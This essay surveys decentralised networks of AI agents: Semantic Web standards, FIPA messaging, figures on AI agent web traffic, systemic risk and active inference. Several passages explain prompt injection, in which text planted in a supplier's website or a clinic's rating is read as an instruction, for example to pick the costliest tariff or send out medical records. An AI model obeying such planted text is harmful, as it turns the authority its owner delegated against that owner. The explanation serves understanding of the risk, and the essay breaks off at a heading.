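# Decentralised webs of interacting AI systems and their systemic risks

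## What is meant by a web of interacting intelligent systems

A decentralised web of interacting AI systems is a computer network in which software belonging to many people and organisations exchanges data, makes requests of other software and acts for its owners. No single party controls which systems join or can switch all of them off. Computer scientists have worked towards such a network since about 2000. The Semantic Web programme of that time aimed to publish web data so that machines could process its meaning, using a common data format (RDF) and formal vocabularies (ontologies). Later proposals include the Spatial Web, which would add devices and physical places, and the agentic web, in which programs that run on language models browse, negotiate and buy things for people.

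These proposals connect simple components with complex ones. In its *Executive Summary of "Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles"*, VERSES, a company that develops AI for the Spatial Web, describes a single planet-scale network in which sensors gather data, intelligent agents (human and artificial) analyse it and plan, and "actors" such as robots, drones or people carry out the plans.

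Links between AI systems may change the risks of deploying them. A fault or a harmful instruction can pass from one system to another, and systems that rely on the same supplier can fail at the same time. But a network of limited systems might also remove the need for a single very powerful one, and its members could check each other's work. Whether these links make deployment more or less dangerous overall is disputed, and discussing the question requires defining some terms first.

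### How the web joins independent machines

Every page or service on the web has an address, which identifies a machine and something stored or running on it. A program such as a browser sends a request to that address, and the machine returns a page, a file or a number, or refuses. Both sides follow the same protocol, an agreed format and order of messages, so neither side's programmers need to know how the other side's software works. Anyone who rents a server and registers a name can publish, and can link to any other address without asking its owner. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, credit this design for the internet's growth into a global public resource, because it let different networks and communities work together while leaving room for human choice.

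AI systems could start using the web before anyone had rebuilt it for them, because a request looks much the same whether a person clicked a link or a script sent it. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), a strategy paper from the body that sets the web's technical standards, reports that all the major AI platforms now provide a browser or a way to operate one. According to the paper, many developers had expected a year earlier that AI systems would bypass the browser and call services directly, through interfaces made for software. Browsers already handle logins, keep sites isolated from one another and verify a site's identity. They also let a person intervene.

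### Simple systems, complex systems and agents

Computer scientists use the word "agent" broadly. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, applies it to any active software component that fulfils a function, from a heating controller to the software that drives a car. The study distinguishes deterministic agents, like the heating controller, from probabilistic ones, whose actions have outcomes that nobody can predict because they depend on too many internal parameters and outside influences.

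The broad use of the word "agent" hides a useful distinction between simple and complex systems. In the narrower sense now common in writing about AI, an agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions, and today it usually runs on a language model. Such an agent is a complex system because nobody can work out its behaviour from its specification. The heating controller is instead a simple system, a networked component with fixed and predictable behaviour.

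In a house with electric heating, a thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature falls below 19 degrees and off again at 20. It is a simple system because that rule describes everything it does. An electricity company's price feed is also simple, since it provides the same service every day, publishing the next day's price for each hour. Suppose the owner then adds a personal AI agent and tells it to keep the house comfortable and the bill low. The agent requests the prices, looks up the weather, lowers the thermostat's setting for the expensive hours, and fills in a form to switch to a cheaper tariff it found on a supplier's website. Nobody wrote out those steps, and the same instruction might lead to different ones next week. The thermostat works exactly as before, but it is no longer possible to predict from its manual how warm the house will be at six in the evening.

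The personal agent may also have its owner's authority to sign in, accept terms and pay, whereas the thermostat has authority over only one switch. Komaitis and Chowdhury describe agents as intermediaries that exercise authority delegated by a human, who remains the principal (the person for whom the agent acts). When an agent has such authority, it matters who granted it, for what, for how long, and whether the owner can withdraw it.

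Prompt injection is useful to attackers because agents have delegated authority. The attacker places text in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, a document or a tool's reply, so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. The attacker needs no executable code, as Le Hegaret points out, and success depends on the agent's authority and on how it handles content from untrusted sources. An instruction on the supplier's website for agents to pick the most expensive tariff might well affect the agent, but it could not affect the thermostat, which takes in only a temperature.

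### Three senses of "decentralised"

A network may be called decentralised because of who owns its parts, who controls what the parts do, or where its data and directories are stored. It can be decentralised in one of these senses and centralised in another. In the house example, ownership is spread out because the householder owns the thermostat, an electricity company owns the price feed and an AI company owns the model behind the agent. But if a million households use that company's agent, one software update can change how a million separately owned homes are heated, so control over behaviour is concentrated. The price data may also be stored on a single server that all the households depend on.

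Proposals for new networks often stress one sense of decentralisation and say less about the others. *The Evolution of Decentralized Systems* (2026) describes Web3, a family of services built around blockchains, as decentralising ownership and trust, and treats the arrival of AI agents as a further stage, "Web4". Decentralisation and autonomy are thus separate properties, and a network can have either without the other. *Intelligent System of Emergent Knowledge* (2025) proposes a network of seven billion humans and AI systems as peers, whose decisions would emerge from their interaction rather than from a central authority. It claims that this network would be immune to single points of failure. Spreading out ownership and authority would not guarantee that, because if most of the AI systems ran the same model, a flaw in the model would be a single point of failure.

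AI agents on the web show the same split. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from HUMAN Security, which detects automated visitors to the websites it protects. In October 2026, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 89% of the agent requests that reached those sites, and Meta's personal agent Muse alone accounted for 59%. Muse had launched on 8 September, so entry was open enough for a newcomer to become the largest source of agent traffic within two months, but two companies still control the software behind most of the requests. The leaders can also change quickly. Perplexity's Comet fell from 41% of requests in August to 3.6% in October, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*.

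Directories can also concentrate a network, though less visibly. Muse signs some of its requests cryptographically, and websites check the signatures against keys that Meta publishes in an online directory. In early November the keys moved from an address under meta.com to one under muse.ai. According to Search Engine Journal, sites that accepted only signatures tied to the old address would then treat the same agent as unverified. A change at one company therefore affected which visitors many separately owned sites could recognise.

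### Systemic risk

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means the risk that an entire financial system or market will collapse. A bank's failure becomes systemic when the creditors who lose money cannot pay their own debts, and defaults spread through institutions that had done nothing wrong.

Darius and colleagues apply the idea to technology with a working definition, which they describe as neither universal nor exhaustive. They define systemic risks as risks of events connected with socio-technical systems (people and technology organised to produce some result) that significantly impair the system or a large part of it, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. The harm can be sudden, as in a blackout, or slow, as in the polarisation that they attribute partly to social media. It also depends on the domain. For example, an attack that blacks out a power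 grid might also stop a gas network, but gas would remain in the pipes.

Their definition depends on the size of the damage and doesn't specify how the damage comes about. They therefore limit their study to harms that emerge from the interaction of more than one agent. This limit is important because damage can be large without being systemic in the sense that matters for connected AI, which is harm to a whole system, or a large part of it, that arises from the links between its parts. If a million thermostats wear out one by one, their owners lose a good deal of money in total, but the loss is not systemic because each thermostat would have failed without the others.

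If a million personal agents read the same price feed and all moved the heating to the cheapest hour of the night, demand in that hour could strain the grid even though every agent did what its owner wanted. This would be emergent behaviour, which Darius and colleagues define as behaviour of the whole that one cannot deduce from its components taken singly (they work through similar herding in a smart-grid scenario). Whether such behaviour settles depends largely on feedback. In the classification they borrow, a loop that carries both reinforcing and inhibiting signals tends to settle, while a loop with only one kind can run away, as a nuclear chain reaction does. A price that rose with demand would inhibit the herding by discouraging latecomers, but in this example the price is fixed the day before, so that signal is missing for the whole night.

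### The risk profile of a system

Darius and colleagues note that risk, in technical usage, is an estimate made from the probability of an event and the extent of its impact, usually in money. Connecting an AI system to a network can change the probability and impact of harm, as well as what kind of harm is possible, how soon anyone notices it and whether anyone can undo it. A risk profile for comparing a system on its own with the same system in a network therefore has five dimensions.

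| Dimension | Thermostat on its own | Agent that can sign in and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | A cold or overheated house | The same, plus unwanted contracts, leaked data and fraudulent payments |
| Likelihood | The maker can measure it by testing | Varies with the task and with what strangers publish |
| Severity | One uncomfortable household | Up to the limit of the owner's accounts; many households if agents share a fault |
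| Detectability | The occupants feel it within hours | Perhaps nobody notices until the next bill |
| Reversibility | Someone turns the dial back | Easy for a setting, harder for a contract, often impossible for leaked data |

An agent can improve some dimensions while worsening others. For example, an agent that compares the thermostat's reading with the weather may detect a broken sensor before the occupants do, which improves detectability even though the agent also adds new kinds of harm.

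Some data exist on how easily agents can be detected. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud, found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026 carried no verified disclosure of identity. Arkose could still recognise that these sessions came from agents, but they were hard to attribute, and a website without specialist tools may not know that an agent visited at all.

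### How much of such a web exists

Le Hegaret collects the main traffic figures available in October 2026 and warns that they come from vendors' own networks, that each vendor measures a different part of the traffic, and that the Asia-Pacific region is underrepresented. More than half of the traffic to sites on the network of Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, no longer starts with a human action. AI accounted for 1.7% of all requests in June on the network of DataDome, a bot-detection firm. Ruishu Information, a Chinese security provider, reports that agents drive 8–12% of the traffic it sees.

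Most automated traffic does not come from agents in the narrow sense. Much of it comes from crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk for search engines or for training AI models. Some counts of "AI agent" traffic include these crawlers. According to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026), DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, but two Meta crawlers made about half of them. Agents that operate a browser made 58.2 million requests in September, less than 1% of the quarter's monthly average.

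The more recent *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) examined 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November and classed 0.2% as agents browsing for a person and 44% as bots. Cloudflare's figure for bots is above 60%. Packer attributes much of the difference to Cloudflare counting every fetch of a web page, while his service counts only visitors whose software runs the page's scripts. His sample covers only a few dozen customers of a two-month-old service, who probably signed up because they had trouble with bots. However, he sells agent detection, so he has a commercial incentive to report a higher number of agents.

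Agent traffic is growing fast from a very small base. The sites that HUMAN protects received about eight times as many agent requests in October as in August. The mix of pages that agents visited changed less. Product and search pages received 79% of agent visits in June and 85% in October, while the share going to checkout and payment pages fell from 2.3% to 1.9%. Rijo notes, however, that the number of checkout requests roughly doubled in October.

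Those percentages probably understate how often agents reach a checkout, because HUMAN counts requests and an agent may load dozens of pages before it reaches one checkout. Packer cites data from Microsoft's analytics service Clarity, which counted whole sessions and found that 25% of agent sessions reached a checkout. An agent that reaches a checkout may not buy anything, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that the security company Cequence recorded a purchase in 3% of agent visits during early holiday deals in November and in 0.2% at normal times. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention firm Forter, reports 197 times as many agent orders on the firm's own network in the days around Black Friday as in the previous year's peak season. That multiple depends heavily on how few such orders there were in 2025.

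All these counts record agents arriving at websites and apps. They provide little evidence about agents dealing with other agents, which is the part of the proposals with the least precedent. The figures show that a small but growing number of complex systems, most of them run by two companies, use services designed for people. Only 20% of the agent orders that Forter tracked in the week of Black Friday went through a protocol made for commerce by software. Ordinary web pages surround the facts with layout and clutter, which leads to wasted processing and extraction errors. Le Hegaret argues that agents would benefit from clearer semantics and explicit descriptions alongside the existing pages.

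## How the Semantic Web tried to make the web usable by machines

*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001), an article in Scientific American, proposed that publishers describe the meaning of their web pages in a form that programs could process. A program of that time could find the headings and links on a clinic's page, but it could not reliably tell that the page belonged to a clinic or that one of the links led to a doctor's CV. With this information added, software agents would be able to run errands across many sites. The agents would not need much intelligence of their own, because publishers would already have spelled out what the pages meant.

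### An errand for two agents

The article opens with a story in which a woman needs to see a specialist and then have a series of physical therapy sessions. Her children, Lucy and Pete, agree to share the driving. At the doctor's office, Lucy uses a handheld browser to ask her agent to arrange the appointments. The agent gets information about the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent and looks up lists of providers. It keeps those that are in her mother's insurance plan, are within 20 miles of her home and have a rating of excellent or very good from a trusted service. It then compares their free appointments with Pete's and Lucy's calendars and produces a plan within a few minutes.

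Pete doesn't like the plan, because the hospital is across town and he would be driving back in rush hour. He has his own agent repeat the search with stricter limits on place and time, and Lucy's agent passes on the data it has already sorted. The second plan has a much closer clinic but comes with two warnings: Pete would have to move a few minor appointments, and the insurer's list does not show the clinic under physical therapists. His agent reports that it has verified the clinic's status by other means. Pete and Lucy both accept the plan, and later that night Pete has the agent explain how it found a clinic that was missing from the list.

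In this story, the doctor, the insurer, the rating service and the clinics all publish data without anyone coordinating them. Earlier AI systems for representing knowledge usually required all users to share one definition of a concept such as "parent" or "vehicle", which became unmanageable as the systems grew. Berners-Lee and colleagues wanted the Semantic Web to be as decentralised as possible and accepted that it would have flaws. The web had grown quickly because it tolerated broken links, and they expected the Semantic Web to tolerate paradoxes and questions that no program could answer.

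### Facts, vocabularies and queries

The Resource Description Framework (RDF) breaks information into triples, each with a subject, a predicate and an object, like a short sentence. Each part can have an identifier of the kind used for web addresses, so two publishers who use one word to mean different things can give each meaning its own identifier. In the article's example, a firm sends clowns to deliver balloons to a customer's clients, using addresses from the customer's database. These are billing addresses, and many are post office boxes, so clowns are sent to post offices. Separate identifiers for "mailing address" and "street address" would have prevented the mistake.

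Three publishers might describe an invented Elm Clinic as follows. The short prefixes stand for the beginnings of longer web addresses.

```
clinic:Elm   rdf:type         clinic:PhysiotherapyPractice .
clinic:Elm   ins:acceptedBy   ins:SilverPlan .
clinic:Elm   rate:grade       "excellent" .
```

The first triple comes from the clinic, the second from an insurer and the third from a rating service. A program can combine them because all three use the same identifier for the clinic.

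An ontology defines the terms. It usually contains a hierarchy of classes and some rules for drawing conclusions, and the standard language for writing one is the Web Ontology Language (OWL). Here a single OWL statement connects the clinic's vocabulary with the insurer's:

```
clinic:PhysiotherapyPractice   owl:equivalentClass   ins:PhysicalTherapist .
```

Lucy's agent could then search the data with SPARQL, the query language for RDF:

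```
SELECT ?provider
WHERE {
  ?provider   rdf:type         ins:PhysicalTherapist .
  ?provider   ins:acceptedBy   ins:SilverPlan .
  ?provider   rate:grade       "excellent" .
}
```

The question mark indicates a blank, and the query returns every value that satisfies all three lines. If the program looks only at the facts as published, it finds nothing, because nobody has described Elm Clinic with the insurer's term. A reasoner, a program that applies the rules of an ontology, supplies the missing fact:

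1. Elm Clinic is a physiotherapy practice.
2. Anything that is a physiotherapy practice is also a physical therapist in the insurer's sense.
3. Therefore, Elm Clinic is a physical therapist in the insurer's sense.

The query now returns Elm Clinic. Pete's agent might have found its unlisted clinic in a similar way. Anyone who knew both the clinic's and the insurer's vocabularies could publish the statement that connects them, so the clinic and the insurer did not have to agree on anything beforehand.

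### How much of the design was built

RDF, OWL and SPARQL belong to a layered design in which each layer relies on those below it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Berners-Lee directed, standardised the lower and middle layers.

| Layer | Its job in the errand | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, text encoding, XML | Give the clinic one name and its data a readable format | Standards, in wide use |
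| RDF and RDF Schema | State facts and simple hierarchies of classes | Standards |
| OWL | Define terms, equivalences and constraints | Standard |
| SPARQL | Find the providers that fit | Standard |
| Rules | Carry rules from one reasoning system to another | A standard exchange format |
| Unifying logic and proof | Show step by step why a clinic qualifies | Early programs, no standard |
| Trust | Decide whose statements the agent accepts | No standard |

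The proof layer would have let an agent check an answer from an unfamiliar source. In the article's example, a user looking for a business contact, Ms Cook, is surprised when an online service reports that she is in Johannesburg. The user's computer requests a proof, the service sends its reasoning in a common language, and an inference engine on the user's computer verifies each step. Some programs could already exchange such proofs in 2001, using preliminary versions of that language.

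Digital signatures would have supported the trust layer by showing who had made a statement. Berners-Lee and colleagues advised that agents should be sceptical of anything they read until they had checked its source. The W3C finished the layers that let a program draw conclusions from statements by unknown sources, but it never standardised the layers for deciding which sources to trust.

### One false triple among valid rules

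The missing layers matter because a reasoner assumes that its input is true. Suppose a licensing authority gives every health business its own number. An ontology can then contain the rule that two records with the same number describe the same business. The rule is valid. Elm Clinic's number is 4471 and that of Riverside Spa, which offers massages, is 4417, but a clerk at the spa transposes two digits:

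```
clinic:Elm      reg:licence   "4471" .
spa:Riverside   reg:licence   "4471" .
```

The reasoner concludes that Riverside Spa and Elm Clinic are the same business, so it applies every fact about one to the other. It infers that Riverside Spa is a physiotherapy practice with an excellent rating, that the Silver Plan accepts it, and that Elm Clinic is at the spa's address. Lucy's query now returns the spa as well, and her agent may choose it if it is closer. Nobody published the false claims about the spa, which the reasoner derived by valid inference from one typing error.

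Hogan's *The Semantic Web: Two Decades On* reviews the main criticisms of the programme and the replies to them. One criticism is that small errors in the input can produce nonsensical conclusions, which a deceptive publisher could exploit. Long chains of inference are more fragile than short ones. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent facts, each with a 99% chance of being true, there is only about an 82% chance that all of them are true.

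An additional rule can expose the error. If the ontology also states that no spa is a physiotherapy practice, the data contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a reasoner that ignored it could "prove" that the Silver Plan accepts every business in the country. A safer program stops and reports the inconsistency, but then one clerk's mistake may hold up every conclusion from the combined data. Hogan lists several remedies, including logics that tolerate contradictions and methods that use the links between sources to estimate which ones deserve trust.

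A signature would not have caught the mistake, because Riverside Spa had published the wrong number itself. A proof would have been more useful, since it would have listed the licence number among its premises, where Pete could have questioned it if he had looked before the appointment. A parody of the errand, *The Semantic Web Might Work This Way Too!*, appeared on a W3C mailing list. In it, Lucy has to arrange the removal of an unnecessary lower body cast from her mother before she can instruct her agent again.

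### Messages between agents and descriptions of services

Shared data would not have been enough for the errand, because the agents also had to negotiate with each other and book things. Researchers on multi-agent systems had been working on negotiation since before the Semantic Web. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which dates from 1996, was the most ambitious attempt to standardise it, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov et al., 2025, revised 2026), a survey of three decades of such work.

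A message in FIPA's language includes both its content and the kind of act it performs, such as requesting, informing or proposing. To book a therapy session, Lucy's agent might send a call for proposals to the agents of three clinics. Two of them propose times, her agent accepts one and rejects the other, and the chosen clinic's agent sends an "inform" message once it has made the booking. FIPA defined these acts in a formal logic of beliefs and intentions. For example, a sender may "inform" another agent of something only if the sender believes it. However, a receiver cannot inspect the sender's beliefs, so the definition provides no way to detect a lie.

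FIPA also standardised the platform on which agents ran, including a directory of agents and a service for carrying their messages. The most widely used software of this kind was JADE. It worked in controlled settings but did not spread across the open web, and Petrova and colleagues attribute this to FIPA's complexity and a mismatch with the web's architecture. A web server can answer each request without remembering the last one, whereas two FIPA agents have to keep track of a whole conversation. Programmers built gateways between the two, but these hid the mismatch without removing it. In an experiment called Agentcities, even agents that complied with the standards needed further agreements, made outside the protocol, before they could work together. (Research on hypermedia multi-agent systems later returned to the problem by building agents around the web's own links.)

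Semantic Web researchers concentrated on describing services so that an agent could use one it had never encountered. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded an early ontology language called DAML, which researchers used to write a vocabulary for services, DAML-S. Its successor, OWL-S, was written in OWL instead of DAML. An OWL-S description has three parts. The profile describes what the service does, so that an agent can choose among services. The process model describes the steps and the inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects of each. The grounding specifies the messages to send.

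For Elm Clinic's booking service, the inputs might be a date range and a patient's name, the output a list of free times, the precondition a doctor's referral and the effect a reserved appointment. Lucy's agent would search a directory for a service with that effect and check whether it could meet the precondition. If it had no referral, it could look for a service that supplied one and call that first. An agent could therefore chain services together for a task that no programmer had planned. Because outputs and effects were described separately, it could also tell before calling a service whether the call would only return information or change something in the world.

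Existing schemes for connecting devices and services, such as Microsoft's Universal Plug and Play, relied on a fixed list of functions that their designers had anticipated. Berners-Lee and colleagues expected semantic descriptions to be more flexible and to cover physical devices too. In their story, when Pete answers the phone, the phone turns down every device in the house that advertises a volume control. The Spatial Web later took the idea of describing physical devices much further.

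### Why the agents did not arrive

Few of these agents ran outside a laboratory. Hendler, who co-wrote the 2001 article, noted in his column *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* (2007) that there was much research and talk about agents but few real-world implementations. McBurney and Luck replied in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* (2007) that agent technologies were pervasive. Both claims can be true, because a company can use agent techniques inside its own systems while no agent crosses the open web as Lucy's did. Petrova and colleagues also find that agents were largely confined to research prototypes and closed systems.

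One early explanation for the lack of standards-based agents was that the standards were not ready. Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall (2006) admitted that the idea remained "largely unrealized" but expected it to succeed once the standards were well established. They were encouraged by scientists' use of ontologies, which they compared to the original web's start among particle physicists at CERN. This explanation looks weak in hindsight, because the W3C went on to complete the standards for data and queries and the agents still did not appear.

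The writer Cory Doctorow had predicted a different obstacle within months of the Scientific American article. Doctorow (2001), in *Metacrap*, argued that the scheme depended on reliable metadata (data that describe other data), which people would not supply. Sellers competing for attention have a reason to lie, some people are too lazy to fill in a title, and people make mistakes even when accuracy would earn them money. Doctorow searched eBay for "plam" and found nine listings for "Plam Pilots", although sellers get fewer bids when their listings do not show up in searches. His examples are anecdotes and do not establish how much bad data a useful system can tolerate. He still saw a place for some metadata, and thought Google's method of counting the links to a page was more reliable because it used what people did rather than what they claimed about themselves.

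Doctorow also doubted that competitors could agree on a vocabulary. A maker of small, efficient washing machines would want buyers to compare energy consumption first, while a maker of showier machines would prefer to start with colour. Hogan notes that an ontology might sensibly state that all mayors are people, but two American towns have elected dogs. The best reply is that agreement takes a lot of work but is possible. Medicine has a detailed shared ontology, SNOMED CT, and looser vocabularies have spread much more widely. Partial agreement is also useful, since someone can publish a mapping between two ontologies for the concepts they agree on.

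The work of annotation was a more practical problem. Turning an existing database into good RDF takes expertise, and the result needs maintenance. Better tools reduced this work. For example, exporters built into Drupal, a common system for running websites, allowed thousands of sites to publish RDF with little effort. But publishers still had little reason to bother until there were applications that used their data, and those applications needed the data first. Many organisations published datasets in the hope that applications would follow, and when few did, many of the datasets went offline. Advertising, which pays for much of the ordinary web, gave publishers no obvious incentive, because an agent that reads a page for its owner does not look at the advertisements.

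Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for marking up web pages, helps test these explanations. It depended on the same careless and competitive publishers, but search engines rewarded those who used it by showing their images, ratings and reviews in search results, which attracts clicks. Publishers adopted it widely. This suggests that a lack of incentives held back annotation more than the effort required or disagreement did, though disagreement may explain why the successful vocabulary was simple.

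Agents like Lucy's did not appear even after many pages had annotations, so a lack of incentives cannot be the whole explanation. Petrova and colleagues call it the primary obstacle in their history of the Semantic Web, but in their introduction they say the main bottleneck was the agents' lack of general reasoning ability. The two claims are consistent if weak agents could not produce applications useful enough to make annotating data worthwhile. Schema.org only partly tests this, because showing a rating or an image in a search result takes much less information than an agent would need to book an appointment.

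More recent events favour the weak-agent explanation. Defending the Semantic Web against the charge that machine learning would make it redundant, Hogan argued that carrying out errands like Lucy's on the web as it stood would require an unprecedented general form of AI. Agents built on language models now search, compare products and sometimes buy things on ordinary pages. They are still unreliable, but they don't need Semantic Web annotations to do this.

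### What survived

Narrower forms of the technology are widely used. Petrova and colleagues report that more than 31% of web pages had schema.org annotations as of 2016, and that the share has grown since. Facebook's Open Graph protocol also puts a form of RDF into pages. Collections such as DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, and Wikidata, which volunteers edit, still publish linked data, meaning RDF in which identifiers lead to further data. Both supply facts to knowledge graphs, which are large databases of things and the relations between them. Google's Knowledge Graph is the best-known example, and eBay, Amazon and Airbnb have announced their own.

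These successes are less decentralised than the original plan. Millions of site owners write schema.org annotations, but largely for a few search engines, and companies own their knowledge graphs. Petrova and colleagues describe the results as domain-specific or centralised, in contrast with the single universal graph the founders had in mind. Central control can improve accuracy, because a search engine can compare many sites and ignore one that makes false claims. This is part of what the trust layer was supposed to let every agent do for itself.

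### From platforms to data to models

Petrova and colleagues' main thesis is that the work of interpretation has moved twice. In FIPA's systems, the platform did much of it, through directories and strict rules for conversation. The Semantic Web moved it into the data, so that fairly simple agents could follow explicit definitions. In today's agents, a language model interprets whatever text it finds. Petrova and colleagues argue that each generation's failures follow from where interpretation took place.

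The paper illustrates the history with publication counts from OpenAlex, an open index of research. It divides each count by the number of computer science works from the same year to allow for the growth of the field.

| Generation | Phrase searched for | Works per 100,000 in computer science |
|---|---|---|
| FIPA-era platforms | "FIPA ACL" or "agent communication language" | 43.6 at the peak in 2003 |
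| Semantic Web | "semantic web service" | 142.5 at the peak in 2008 |
| Language-model agents | "agentic AI" | 272.7 in 2025; 806.6 in January–May 2026 |

The order of the three waves is probably right, because alternative search phrases put the peaks in similar years. The heights of the peaks are much less certain. For the first five months of 2026, these alternative phrases gave values from 679.7 to 1,444. OpenAlex also covers conference papers from before 2002 poorly, so the survey does not rely on the apparent earlier peak of FIPA research. The term "agentic AI" came into general use only in late 2023, so searching for it misses older work on similar systems.

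A more basic limit is that the counts measure how often researchers use a phrase. A paper that criticises agentic AI counts as much as one that builds an agent, and neither shows that anyone has deployed an agent. The counts therefore show where research attention went, but they cannot test the claim about where interpretation happens. How current agents reach services is better evidence. Most of the agent orders in Forter's Black Friday figures bypassed the protocols made for software, which suggests that those agents had to interpret shops built for people. Even the newer protocols leave much of the interpretation to the model. In the Model Context Protocol, for example, developers describe their tools in ordinary language and need no formal ontology.

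Moving interpretation into models makes agents more tolerant of errors, contradictions and differences in wording. A language model can usually work out that a "Plam Pilot" is a Palm Pilot, and it does not infer that every claim is true when two pages contradict each other. It also needs no mapping between "physiotherapy practice" and "physical therapist". These problems were serious obstacles for the Semantic Web, and models handle most of them without any work by the publisher.

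A language model's interpretations are harder to inspect than a reasoner's. When the reasoner confuses Riverside Spa with Elm Clinic, it can list the facts and rules it used, and Pete can trace the error to one licence number. Once someone corrects the number and reruns the reasoner, every false conclusion based on the old number disappears. Suppose instead that a language model reads on the spa's website that "most insurance plans welcome our therapists" and concludes that the Silver Plan will pay. Pete can ask the model for its reasons, but its explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. He also has no single rule to correct, and the model may interpret a similar sentence differently tomorrow. Petrova and colleagues therefore describe the meaning of tools in such systems as non-verifiable.

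Replacing reasoners with language models also exposes the system to prompt injection. A false triple can do a lot of damage to a reasoner's output, but only through conclusions that the rules allow. A reasoner would never treat a clinic's rating as an instruction to send Lucy's medical records elsewhere, but a language model might if an attacker had written that instruction into the rating. The change therefore probably makes failures from small errors and mismatched vocabularies less likely, but it adds a new kind of harm and makes mistakes harder to detect.

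Some newer systems combine the two approaches. Microsoft's NLWeb, for instance, lets people and agents ask a website questions in ordinary language and draws on the site's schema.org data. An agent that used both approaches could read the spa's claim with a language model, then look for an explicit statement from the insurer before booking anything. That check would work only if the insurer published such a statement and kept it correct, and the insurer in Pete and Lucy's story had left the clinic off its list.

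## Proposals that link devices, models and people in one network

The Semantic Web gave agents facts about pages, businesses and people. Several later designs add sensors and machines to the same network, so that an agent could read a thermometer or direct a drone as easily as it looks up a clinic. They differ mainly in what the network's members send one another.

| Design | What goes in | What members exchange | What comes out | Tests so far |
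|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference ecosystem | Sensor readings | Probabilities | Shared beliefs, and actions based on them | Numerical experiments |
| Spatial Web | Descriptions of places, devices, people and rules | Requests to do things, with credentials and contracts | Permitted or refused activities | Trial projects |
| Hypermedia multi-agent systems | Web pages and device descriptions | Links and forms | Actions that agents find along the way | Research demonstrators |
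| Gaia Network | Field data and causal models | Model parameters and predictions | Forecasts and recommendations | One farming demonstration |

### Machines that share beliefs

The planet-scale network in VERSES's executive summary comes from a longer white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, which first appeared in 2022. In it, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) argue that the most capable AI will probably emerge from many connected systems rather than from a single model with more data and layers. They take the idea from biology. A brain consists of neurons that each do something fairly simple, and a school of fish can sense how light varies across a stretch of water although each fish detects only the light where it swims. Friston and colleagues call such intelligence nested, because capable systems contain less capable ones and may be part of larger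 ones.

The proposed method, active inference, gives each agent a generative model, which is a set of probabilities describing how hidden states of the world cause the readings the agent receives. For example, a heating agent cannot directly observe whether anyone is at home, but its model can include how often a hall movement sensor fires when people are in and when they are out. The agent revises its beliefs when a reading arrives, and revises the model itself over a longer period. Its preferences take the form of expectations, so an agent that prefers the living room to be at 20 degrees "expects" that temperature and turns on the heating to reach it.

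A single quantity, variational free energy, scores how well the agent is doing, and the agent tries to keep it low. It equals complexity minus accuracy:

```
F  =  D_KL[ q(s) || p(s) ]  −  E_q[ ln p(o|s) ]
           complexity              accuracy
```

- *s* is the hidden state (someone is at home, or nobody is), and *o* is the observation (the sensor fired).
- *p(s)* is the probability the agent gave each state before the observation, and *q(s)* is the probability it gives each state now.
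- *p(o|s)* is the probability of the observation if state *s* is the true one, and *ln* is the natural logarithm.
- *D_KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new beliefs have moved from the old ones.
- *E_q* is an average over the states, weighted by the agent's new beliefs.

Suppose the heating agent starts with a 50% probability that someone is at home. The sensor fires in 80% of the hours when someone is at home and in 20% of the hours when nobody is, because a dog sets it off. It has just fired. The table shows the scores for three beliefs the agent might adopt.

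| Belief that someone is at home | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (ignore the sensor) | 0 | −0.92 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.19 | −0.50 | 0.69 |
| 94% | 0.47 | −0.30 | 0.77 |

An agent that ignores the sensor explains the reading poorly, and one that jumps to 94% changes its belief more than the reading justifies. Free energy is lowest at 80%, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives. In a case this small, the agent could apply the rule directly. With thousands of hidden states, the exact calculation takes too much computation, but the agent can approximate the answer by lowering free energy step by step.

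When planning, the agent applies a similar score to the observations it expects from each action. The score favours actions that lead to preferred outcomes and actions that reduce uncertainty. Friston and colleagues describe the drive to reduce uncertainty as curiosity. A heating agent unsure whether anyone is home might therefore check a second sensor before heating the house.

### What the agents send each other

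Friston and colleagues explain the exchange of beliefs with a version of the story of the blind men and the elephant. A person in a dark room with a large animal could feel a tail, then legs, then a trunk, and slowly work out that it was an elephant. Six people spread around the room could work it out much faster by telling each other what they felt, but only if they all had the same concepts of a trunk, a leg and a tail. Agents must likewise share part of their generative models before one can use another's beliefs.

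Mathematically, the network is a factor graph, a diagram that breaks one large probability model into smaller pieces (factors) and shows which pieces exchange messages. Each agent is a cluster of factors, and some factors, such as "who is at home", appear in several agents. Each message contains a list of probabilities, the shared factor they concern and the message's origin. An agent can therefore learn about things that only other agents' sensors can detect. It attends to the messages it expects to learn the most from.

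Like RDF triples, such messages cannot carry a prompt injection, because the receiver can only use them to change a probability. But an attacker could still send a false belief with a high confidence attached, and honest agents can also mislead each other.

### The same evidence by two paths

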